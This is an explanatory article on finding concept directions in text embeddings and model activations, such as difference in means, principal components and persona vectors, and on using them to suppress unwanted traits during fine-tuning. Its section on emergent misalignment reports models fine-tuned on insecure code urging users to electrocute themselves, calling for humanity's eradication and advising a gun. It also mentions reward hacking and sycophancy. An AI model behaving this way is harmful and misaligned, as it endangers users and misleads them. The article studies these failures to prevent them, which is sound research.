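# Using embedding-space directions to steer or suppress what language models learn

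## Embeddings, activations and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. It computes with numbers, so it first turns the text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Texts with related meanings tend to have related vectors, and some concepts, such as flattery and malice, seem to correspond roughly to a direction among those vectors. Researchers can therefore use geometry to estimate how flattering a text is, or to make a model's answers more flattering. More recently, they have used such directions during training to control what a model learns from its examples. They might drop the examples that lie far along a direction, remove the direction from the model's internal vectors, or, counterintuitively, add the unwanted direction while the model trains.

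### From text to vectors

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model predicts text step by step. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might be 1777). A lookup table turns that number into a vector. At this point, "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans, apart from some information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector using information from other tokens, so the vectors for the two meanings of "bank" become different. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

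An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer for one token. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing side effects of training, writes it as h_{L,t}(x), for layer L, token t and input text x. A 100-token text therefore has 3,000 activations in a 30-layer model. Each layer adds to a running vector, which many papers call the "residual stream".

An embedding is a single vector for a whole piece of text. (Engineers also use the word for the entries of the lookup table.) It usually comes from a sentence encoder, a separate model built only to produce such vectors. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. A pretrained language model produces one vector per token, and a pooling step, often a plain average, merges them into one. Further training on pairs of texts then moves the vectors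 of matching texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Each encoder's vectors have a fixed size regardless of the text's length, ranging from 768 to 3,072 numbers across the encoders in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026).

Some people skip the encoder and average a language model's own activations, but without extra training these averages can be poor at comparing meanings. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, by measuring how well the similarity of two vectors tracked reference ratings of how similar the two sentences were. Across seven benchmarks, the averaged BERT vectors reached a mean rank correlation of about 55 out of 100. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 61. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, the same base BERT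 model reached 75.

An encoder's embedding describes a text, so a researcher can use it to sort or filter training examples, but cannot simply add it to another model's activations. The two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if the numbers matched, that would not help much. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that carrying a direction from one place to another requires an explicit map even within a single model.

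### Length, dot product and cosine

The geometry is the same in two dimensions as in 3,072, so this example uses two. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that goes 3 to the right and 4 up. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both entries by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow in the same direction with a length of 1. A vector of length 1 is called a unit vector, and it represents only a direction.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. In this example, (0.6, 0.8) is the direction of malice, and three texts have the following vectors.

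| Text | Vector | Length | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2 | 0.89 |
| B | (4, 2) | 4.47 | 4 | 0.89 |
| C | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product of a text's vector with a unit vector is the projection, the text's position along the axis. Text C has the longest vector of the three but projects to zero because its vector is at a right angle to the axis. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction) and does not depend on those lengths. B is A doubled, so it ranks above A by projection but ties with A by cosine.

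Using either number assumes that angles, or angles and lengths, are meaningful in the space being measured. Yao and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. At certain points inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, one can transform the vectors so that their angles change but the model's outputs do not. An angle measured there therefore reflects which of several equivalent sets of weights the model has, not what the model computes. The transformation does not change the residual stream, where the usual steering methods operate.

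### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in their representation spaces (Nguyen and Leng, 2025, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*). In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by treating an activation h as a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If one of these vectors represents malice, adding more of it or removing it should change the malice and leave the other concepts unchanged.

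The idea that models encode concepts as directions remains a hypothesis. Braun separates a weak version (models encode some concepts approximately this way) from a strong one (they encode all or nearly all of them this way). The weak version has decent support. Simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an activation's entries can detect sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along the corresponding directions changes the model's behaviour. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) add some theoretical support in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They analyse a simplified mathematical model of text and find that the standard training objective and procedure together favour linear representations. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta.

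The strong version looks wrong. Models can represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and a circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't capture one. Braun also considers the strong version almost certainly false.

Even when a concept has a direction, that direction may also capture other concepts. Directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other. In older word vectors, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a result near "nurse", because gender and profession were entangled. A single contrast is also ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng note that "king" against "queen" could mean male against female, words starting with k against words starting with q, or neighbouring cards in a deck. Researchers therefore usually average over many texts on each side of a contrast and take the difference between the averages.

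Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is several related claims, because "direction" can mean either a displacement added to an activation or a set of weights used to read a concept from it. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different mathematical objects. A direction that detects flattery well may not produce flattery when added to an activation.

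### What training does to a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers. A large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. Language models are usually trained on the next-token loss, which is −log p for each token of a training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training aims to reduce the average loss over many tokens.

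For every weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient of a single example describes the update that training on it would cause. This is useful because two texts that look nothing alike can push the weights in similar directions.

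One can also take the gradient with respect to an activation instead of a weight. A small shift of the activation along the reversed gradient would then lower the loss. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compute the cosine between the reversed gradient and the direction of an unwanted trait. The training signal amplifies the trait if the cosine is positive and weakens it if the cosine is negative.

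Fine-tuning is further training of a capable model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, often conversations. Developers can choose which tokens count towards the loss. Grant and colleagues count all of them, while Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues count only those in the assistant's replies (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA) to reduce the computing resources needed for training. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, to give the new weights W + s·BA, where s is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with adapters of rank 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can use, but it doesn't prevent an unwanted direction from being one of them.

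In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of imitating a reference text. Each answer receives a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward may come from an automatic test or from a second model that predicts human preferences. What the model learns therefore depends on the quality of the reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) names two typical results of a flawed reward: reward hacking, where the model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended, and sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear.

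### Wanted and unwanted behaviour in the same data

A reward that favours both good answers and flattering ones teaches both, and ordinary fine-tuning data have the same problem. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, give a harmless example. They rewrote the correct answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in all capitals. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both traits and shows them even on prompts unrelated to maths. If the developer wanted only the capitals, the next-token loss would not separate the two traits, since every token of every answer exhibits both. Tan and colleagues call learning one trait without the other selective learning. The developer could rewrite the data in English or add English examples, but with subtler traits, somebody has to notice the trait first.

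The more alarming case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, at odds with what the developers intended and with people's interests. Domingues and colleagues recount how Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on insecure computer code. The resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to programming included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and calls for the eradication of humanity. Reddy and colleagues report that fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that came with a harmless educational reason. The effect apparently depends on the context in which the insecure code appears, as well as on the code itself.

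A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice has learned what it was trained on, which does not count as emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues apply the term only if fine-tuning causes the increase in harmful behaviour, both the prompts and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the training data, and the change is not just a loss of competence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that almost any narrow fine-tuning, even on secure code, can weaken a model's good behaviour in some area, so the fair comparison is between matched models. In one such pair, the model trained on secure code suggested ending a friendship, while the model trained on insecure code answered the same prompt with "track them down and confront them with a gun."

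Other groups have produced the effect without insecure code, using incorrect advice or reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking the score. Tan and colleagues even produced it with harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, so the simplest remedy, filtering out harmful-looking examples, is not enough.

Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior so broadly. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general direction in the model's activations. Direct evidence that training can do this comes from a different setting. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a "teacher" model with a trait-inducing prompt wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model was fine-tuned on them. During training, the student's activations shifted steadily along the teacher's trait direction. Students trained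 on numbers from a neutrally prompted teacher showed hardly any such shift.

### Changing a running model and changing what it learns

If an unwanted trait has a direction, developers can try to suppress it by subtracting that direction from the activations whenever the model writes an answer. This is called steering at inference time. It doesn't change the weights, so the correction has to run whenever the model is used, and the original behaviour comes back if someone switches it off. An instruction in the prompt has the same limitation.

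*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses the same trait vector to compare steering during text generation with steering during fine-tuning. In one condition, the researchers subtracted the vector from the original model's activations as it generated text, without any fine-tuning. In the other, they added it to the activations throughout fine-tuning. In the recipe that Grant and colleagues describe for this second approach, the vector is removed when training ends. Any effect it had is then in the weights, and users get an ordinary model that runs without the vector.

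## Building a concept axis from two sets of sentences

A trait vector is usually a difference in means. To build one for flattery, a researcher collects flattering sentences and plain ones, converts each into a vector, and subtracts the average plain vector from the average flattering one. The result points from plain text towards flattering text. This method works on a sentence encoder's embeddings and on a language model's activations, though activations take more preparation.

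### The recipe with embeddings

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, set out the embedding version as an algorithm, which they call Concept Vector Projection. They wanted to measure how positive or negative a sentence in a story or a hymn is, but the steps would be the same for flattery or malice:

1. Collect two sets of sentences, one for each end of the concept.
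2. Turn every sentence into an embedding with the same encoder.
3. Average the embeddings in each set, entry by entry, to get μ⁺ and μ⁻.
4. Subtract one average from the other: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
5. Divide v by its own length to get a unit vector, v̂ = v / ‖v‖.
6. Score any new sentence, with embedding e, by its projection e · v̂.

This example uses made-up embeddings of three numbers. Two flattering sentences have the embeddings (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.4), and two plain ones have (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4). The averages are (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) for the flattering sentences and (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) for the plain ones. Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives (0.6, 0.1, 0). Dividing this difference by its length, √(0.6² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.608, gives the unit axis, about (0.986, 0.164, 0).

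A new sentence with the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) scores 0.5 × 0.986 + 0.5 × 0.164 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.575. The flattering average scores 0.838 and the plain average 0.230, so the midpoint is 0.534. The new sentence is therefore slightly closer to the flattering average, at 57% of the way from the plain average to the flattering one.

The third entry is 0.4 in all four example sentences, so it cancels in the subtraction and doesn't affect any score. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, so if the flattering sentences are also longer, the axis will partly measure length.

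Scores are compared with the midpoint because zero has no special meaning. All four example sentences have positive scores, including the plain ones. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) likewise found that "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of zero on a gender axis, with "female" further along.

The method also relies on averaging to remove everything else the sentences are about. Lyngbaek and colleagues assume that this unrelated content behaves like random noise with a mean of zero, in which case averaging more sentences leaves much less of it. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of 768 independent entries, and the two sets contain n₁ and n₂ sentences, the noise left in the difference between the two averages has a typical length of σ√(768 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)). That is about 12.4σ for ten sentences in each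 set, and 2.9σ for the 204 positive and 168 negative sentences they used. Real entries aren't independent, so the exact figures are unreliable. The researchers give no minimum number of sentences and leave the question to future work.

### Other ways to choose a direction

The difference in means gives the direction along which the averages of the two sets are farthest apart. It doesn't account for how widely the sentences scatter around those averages. Three common alternatives use other criteria and can give quite different axes from the same data.

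The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Computing it doesn't require labels. In the example above, most of the variation is between flattering and plain sentences, so the first principal component is about (0.998, 0.057, 0), only six degrees from the difference in means. But suppose the third entry reflects the subject of the sentence and is 0.9 for the first sentence in each set and −0.1 for the second. Each set's average stays the same, so the difference in means does too, but the first principal component becomes (0, 0, 1), which measures only the subject.

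Someone therefore has to check what a principal component measures. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' answers to a survey about moral violations, and warned that the resulting axes have no immediate interpretation. He had to examine how each group of questions contributed to the largest axis before concluding that it mostly reflected loyalty. A principal component's sign is also arbitrary, so it doesn't show which end is the flattering one.

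A linear classifier uses the labels to learn a weight for each entry, so that the weighted sum separates the two sets. The weights form a direction. A support vector machine chooses them to make the gap between the closest sentences of opposite sets as wide as possible. In the example, those sentences are (0.7, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and the resulting axis is (0.8, 0.6, 0), about 27 degrees from the difference in means. Logistic regression, another linear classifier, minimises the prediction error on the labels. If the sentences in each set scatter equally in all directions, the best classifier has the same direction as the difference in means. Otherwise, it gives less weight to directions in which sentences within a set vary more. This often makes it better at telling the sets apart, but with thousands of entries and only a few hundred sentences, many directions separate the examples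 perfectly, some of them by chance.

Mean-centring is for cases where the concept has no obvious opposite. It's easy to collect fantasy stories, but what would the opposite of a fantasy story be? Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, average the activations for the target texts and subtract the average for a sample of general training text. They model each activation as

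xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the concept, αᵢ is how strongly the text shows it, b is an offset that all the model's activations share, and vᵢ is noise. Averaging many target texts removes the noise but leaves αf + b, where α is the average strength. The average of general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves the concept. The ordinary difference in means removes b as well, since both sets contain it.

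Without centring, the offset is large enough to obscure the concept a vector is meant to represent. Jorgensen and colleagues computed average vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found the tokens that best matched each vector. Before centring, all three vectors had the same top five tokens, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the matches for fantasy included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and those for sports included "victorious" and "triumph". They also steered another model, GPT-J, with vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring increased accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at the best layer, but it didn't help at every layer.

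Subtracting general text leaves unwanted features in the axis when the target texts share them but general text does not. Suppose general text averages (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) in the worked example. Subtracting this from the flattering average gives (0.4, 0, 0.3), or (0.8, 0, 0.6) as a unit vector. The third entry, which had nothing to do with flattery, now has a large weight.

The new sentence's position depends heavily on the choice of method:

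| Method | What it optimises or estimates | Axis in the example | Position of (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) from the plain average (0%) to the flattering average (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Distance between the two averages | (0.986, 0.164, 0) | 57% |
| First principal component | Variance of all the sentences together | (0.998, 0.057, 0) | 52% |
| Support vector machine | Gap between the closest opposite sentences | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 78% |
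| Mean-centring | How the target average departs from general text | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 13% |

Four sentences are far too few for a real axis. Larger samples would reduce the disagreement between the methods but not eliminate it, because the methods measure different things.

### From gender to morality to sentiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News articles with word2vec, a method similar to GloVe. A gender direction computed from a single pair of words, such as by subtracting "he" from "she", is unreliable because words can have several uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. The researchers therefore took ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the first principal component of the ten differences.

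This is similar to a difference in means, but not identical. If the ten differences are d₁ to d₁₀, the difference between the average female word and the average male word is their average, and its direction is the unit vector u that maximises the sum of u · dᵢ. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues maximises the sum of (u · dᵢ)² instead. The two methods give similar directions if all the pairs point roughly the same way. A pair that points the opposite way partly cancels the others in the average, but it strengthens the principal component because its dot product is squared.

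A single component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than it would for ten random vectors. To check that the pairs captured gender, the researchers asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers then predicted each word's gender from which half of a pair it was closer to. Using "she" and "he", they correctly predicted the gender of 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones, while using "Mary" and "John" gave the correct gender for only 75% of the definitional words.

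They also projected the names of occupations onto the axis from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypical the jobs were. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they're unrelated.) The correlation with positions from a different embedding, GloVe, was higher, at 0.81. These human checks are decent evidence that gender has a direction in word vectors, but they tested individual pairs, not the combined axis.

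The moral direction applied a similar idea to whole sentences. An earlier system, the Moral Choice Machine, embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?", a yes answer and a no answer. Its score was cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question), averaged over ten question templates. If all the vectors have length one, each template's score equals question · (yes − no), which is a projection onto the difference between the embeddings of two single sentences.

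Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, ran this system with two encoders. They compared its scores for verbs with an older measure, which rates a word by how close its vector is to those of pleasant and unpleasant words. The correlation was 0.73 using the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 using Sentence-BERT, the encoder by Reimers and Gurevych. Both scores come from embeddings, so these high correlations show that two measures derived from text statistics agree with each other, but not whether either agrees with human judgments.

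The same paper also replaced the yes and no answers with a principal component. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) developed this version in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* and tested it on people. They chose positive, neutral and negative verbs, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal", and put each into several question templates. They averaged each verb's embeddings across the templates and took the first principal component of these averages. They had no pair differences to use, because good and bad actions don't come in natural pairs as "she" and "he" do.

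The axis explained 25.64% of the variance, which is not the majority the paper claims but is about twice the 12.11% that the first component explained with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The comparison with people is more persuasive. The researchers asked 29 students and 234 crowd workers yes-or-no questions about actions, many of them in context, and scores on the axis had correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 with the two groups' answers. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4, so the score didn't depend only on the verb. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, although the students were evenly split and the crowd workers mostly approved, and "helping old people" scored only 0.1.

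The results depended heavily on the choice of verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component explained an average of 14.73% of the variance, and its correlation with people's answers ranged from none to moderate. The researchers did not label the verbs as good or bad, but they chose verbs that differed mainly in how good they were, so the method still relied on human judgement.

Lyngbaek and colleagues returned to using labels and the plain difference in means. Their main corpus, Fiction4, has 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. Annotators rated each sentence from 1 to 9, and the researchers treated sentences with an average rating of 7 or more as positive and 3 or less as negative. They built the axis from 40% of the positive and negative sentences, then tested it on the rest and all the neutral ones.

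On Fiction4, the axis reached a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. The best existing sentiment model reached 0.60, two dictionary-based tools reached about 0.5, and the annotators agreed with one another at 0.63. On the fairy tales, a model specialised in nineteenth-century Danish and Norwegian did better than the axis, with 0.72 against 0.66. The axis also gave graded scores. The existing models were trained to sort text into positive, neutral and negative, and their scores clustered around three values.

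Fiction4 favours the axis because the sentences used to build the axis came from the same corpus. A fairer test is EmoBank, which has 8,870 sentences from blogs, letters, newspapers and other sources. There the axis had a smaller lead, scoring 0.67 against 0.65 for its best rival. It won clearly on fiction but lost on letters, blogs and essays. Even so, a simple subtraction over 372 labelled sentences did about as well overall as models trained specifically for sentiment.

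### Extracting a direction from a model's own activations

A language model's activations depend on what the model is doing as well as on what the text is about. A researcher who wants a direction for malicious behaviour can therefore have the model behave maliciously and record its activations. Grant and colleagues do this with a method called persona vectors. Their main example is an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

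The researchers start with a list of questions likely to bring out the trait. The model answers each question under an instruction to be an evil assistant, combined with one of five more detailed descriptions of the trait. It also answers the question under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." A second language model rates how evil each answer is, from 0 to 100. The researchers also use this rating, called the trait expression score, to evaluate models after training. They keep a pair of answers only if the answer given under the evil instruction scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

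The filter matters because models don't always follow such instructions. A model with safety training might refuse to be evil, and without the filter its refusals would go into the evil average. The choice of judge affects whether some answers near the cutoff of 50 pass. Grant and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 9.9 points below the median when they compared four judging models on the same answers.

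Next, they average the activations over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the tokens of the prompt. This gives one vector per answer at each layer, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. They average these vectors over all the evil answers, do the same for the helpful ones, and subtract:

v_L = mean of h̄_L over evil answers − mean of h̄_L over helpful answers

Here h̄_L is the average activation of one answer at layer L. The model has 28 layers, so the procedure gives 28 candidate directions. The researchers use the one from layer 20 for most of their experiments.

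The main text of the paper calls the second set of answers "anti-trait", but the appendix makes clear that they come from the neutral prompt. The axis therefore runs from ordinary helpfulness to evil. This is sensible if the aim is to change the model's normal behaviour, but it makes the method a little like mean-centring, with ordinary answers as the baseline. Using conspicuously kind answers instead might give a different axis.

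The two methods also scale the vector differently. Concept Vector Projection scales it to length one, because only the direction matters for scoring. When Grant and colleagues add the vector to activations during fine-tuning, they keep its original length and multiply it by a chosen strength. A strength of 1 shifts an activation by the difference between the average helpful answer and the average evil one.

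### Activations or a sentence encoder?

The main advantage of using the model's own activations is that researchers can add the resulting direction to the model, remove it, or compare it with a gradient. They can't do this directly with an encoder's axis, because it lies in a different space. They can also look for the layer where the direction works best. The drawback is that they need access to the model's internals, a set of generated answers and a judge, and they have to repeat the extraction for every model. Activations also don't benefit from the extra training that encoders get for comparing meanings.

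A sentence encoder needs only the text, so the same axis can score human writing and the output of models whose weights are secret. With a multilingual encoder, the axis can even work across languages. Lyngbaek and colleagues built one from a mixture of Danish and English sentences, and it did slightly better on the original Danish texts than on English translations of them.

How well an encoder's axis works still depends on the encoder, as with the moral direction. It also isn't clear whether encoder embeddings or activations measure a concept more accurately. Lyngbaek and colleagues used only an encoder, while Grant and colleagues used only activations and studied different concepts, so their results can't be compared.

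An encoder's axis can also filter another model's output. Schramowski and colleagues used their moral direction, which comes from BERT, to make GPT-2's writing less toxic. At each step, they appended each candidate for the next token to the text so far, scored the result on the moral axis and discarded candidates below a threshold, always keeping at least five. They ran this on 100,000 prompts from a standard toxicity test. Without the filter, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of the toxic prompts. With the threshold at zero, this fell to 31%. Because GPT-2's weights were unchanged, the filter had to score every candidate at every step whenever the model was used.

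## Whether an axis measures the intended concept

Subtracting one average from another always produces an axis, even if somebody sorted the sentences at random. To call the result a flattery axis, a researcher has to accept five premises:

1. The two sets of sentences differ in how flattering they are.
2. They don't differ systematically in anything else.
3. The space represents flattery along a line.
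4. The axis also works on new text, and keeps working as training changes the model's weights.
5. Moving activations along the axis makes the model's answers more or less flattering.

Adding an axis to a model's activations during fine-tuning requires all five premises, but ranking texts with a fixed encoder does not require the last one or the part about changing weights.

### Whether the sets contain the concept

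Rating the example answers, as Grant and colleagues do, catches obvious failures such as refusals in the "evil" set, but it doesn't define the concept. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) describes two contrasts that could give a sycophancy axis. The established method leaves the user's belief in the prompt, forces the model to agree once and disagree once, and takes the difference in activations. The resulting direction may mix sycophancy with the representation of the answer. The paper's alternative holds the answer fixed and compares a prompt that states the belief with one that doesn't.

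This keeps differences between answers from affecting the axis, but a model can register what a user believes without giving in to it. The new axis suits the researchers' purpose of intervening only when the user has stated a belief. It would probably be a poor measure of how sycophantic an answer is, because the answers didn't vary when the axis was built.

### What else differs between the sets

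*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example of an axis capturing an unintended difference in an image generator's text encoder. If the prompts for youth mention women and the prompts for old age mention men, moving along the "age" axis also changes the person's gender.

A steering vector can also capture a preference for one answer label, a confound that is harder to see. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined steering vectors for reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. When the models got contradiction items wrong, they nearly always answered "entailment". Successes and failures therefore differed in the label given, and a vector built from them mostly captured a preference for one label. Steering with the first principal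 component instead didn't help, and it reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

The choice of neutral sentences can also create similarities between axes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. It built axes for six moral concepts (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), using 32 pairs of sentences for each. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. For comparison, it built axes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Each axis was the weight vector of a linear classifier.

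| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine between axes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | One pool of 40, shared by all concepts | 0.53 |
| Moral | A matched partner for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Non-moral | A matched partner for each sentence | 0.013 |

Tense and topic are unrelated, so their axes should be almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0. The non-moral axes were almost at right angles with matched pairs, but with the shared pool they looked twice as similar to one another as the moral axes did.

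A simplified calculation with differences in means shows why. Suppose the average activation is m + a₁ for concept 1's texts and m + a₂ for concept 2's, where m is what all text has in common. The shared neutral pool has its own peculiarities, b, so its average is m + b. Subtracting this average gives the axes a₁ − b and a₂ − b, which both contain −b. If a₁, a₂ and b have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of the axes is ‖b‖² and each axis has a squared length of 2‖b‖², so their cosine is 0.5 even though the concepts have nothing in common. This is close to the measured 0.53, but some of the agreement may be luck, because classifier weights needn't behave like differences in means.

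With matched pairs, each concept has its own neutral average, m + b₁ or m + b₂, so the axes no longer share a −b. Matching also reduces the influence of unrelated content on each axis. If the pair is "She mocked the new clerk in front of the customers" and "She greeted the new clerk in front of the customers", the clerk, the customers and the sentence length contribute about equally to both embeddings and cancel in the subtraction.

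Something in the moral axes survived the matching, since 0.26 is far above 0.013, but Reblitz-Richardson isn't sure that it is morality. Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners, and matching cancels only what both halves of a pair contain. Only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, was emotional, so the comparison can't show whether several emotional concepts would share a direction. Matched pairs about non-moral emotions would test this, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, but the study didn't include them. A malice axis could have the same problem if the malicious answers are more heated than the helpful ones.

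Subtracting means seems to need matching more than training a classifier does. Reblitz-Richardson's moral axes had a mean cosine of 0.41 at the first layer when computed as differences in means, and 0.22 when taken from classifier weights. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

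Sentence encoders have their own biases. *From Semantics to Style* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) gives an example in which changing a sentence's vocabulary affects an encoder's similarity score more than changing its subject, although people would say only the change of subject alters the meaning. A flattery axis from such an encoder might respond mainly to words like "brilliant" and "insightful".

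Yamauchi and Aizawa also trained small linear layers on top of frozen encoders, using 21 datasets. A layer trained to compare meanings on one dataset generally did well on the others. But when the task was to recognise a style, such as offensive or poetic writing, layers trained on other datasets scored much lower than a layer trained on that style. They conclude that the embeddings mainly encode meaning and need substantial transformation to bring out style. This makes flattery harder to measure, because it is partly a matter of tone.

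Negation is a useful test because it reverses a sentence's meaning while changing very few words. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2026) estimated the average shift in an embedding when a sentence becomes negative, conditional or more polite, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each of seven languages. They then predicted the embeddings of held-out altered sentences. Across three encoders, the mean cosine between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness, which varied the most.

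So encoders do register negation fairly consistently. But a sentence shares most of its words with its negation, so their embeddings probably start out close together, which may partly explain the high cosine. The result also doesn't guarantee that a flattery axis scores "your essay is brilliant" well above "your essay isn't brilliant", so a researcher has to check such pairs directly.

### Concepts that don't fit on one line

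Suppose flattery has two parts, praise and agreement, and the embedding space represents them in separate dimensions. Half of the flattering sentences contain only praise, at (1, 0), and half contain only agreement, at (0, 1). The plain sentences are at (0, 0). The axis is the difference in means, (0.5, 0.5). A text that praises the user but contradicts them, at (1, −1), projects to zero on this axis, the same as plain text. Removing the axis from a praise-only sentence moves it from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so half of the praise remains.

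The remedy is to keep both directions. Two directions span a plane, and more directions span a larger subspace. If u₁ to uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors, a text's position in the subspace is the list of its k projections, h · u₁ to h · uₖ, whereas a single axis gives only one number.

Morality seems to need a subspace. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the mean cosine between moral axes was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, and the best single direction accounted for only 38% of the variance of the six axes. These results rule out a single moral direction, but they don't show how many dimensions morality has. The axes spanned five dimensions, which was the most the method could find for six axes, and six random directions would also span five.

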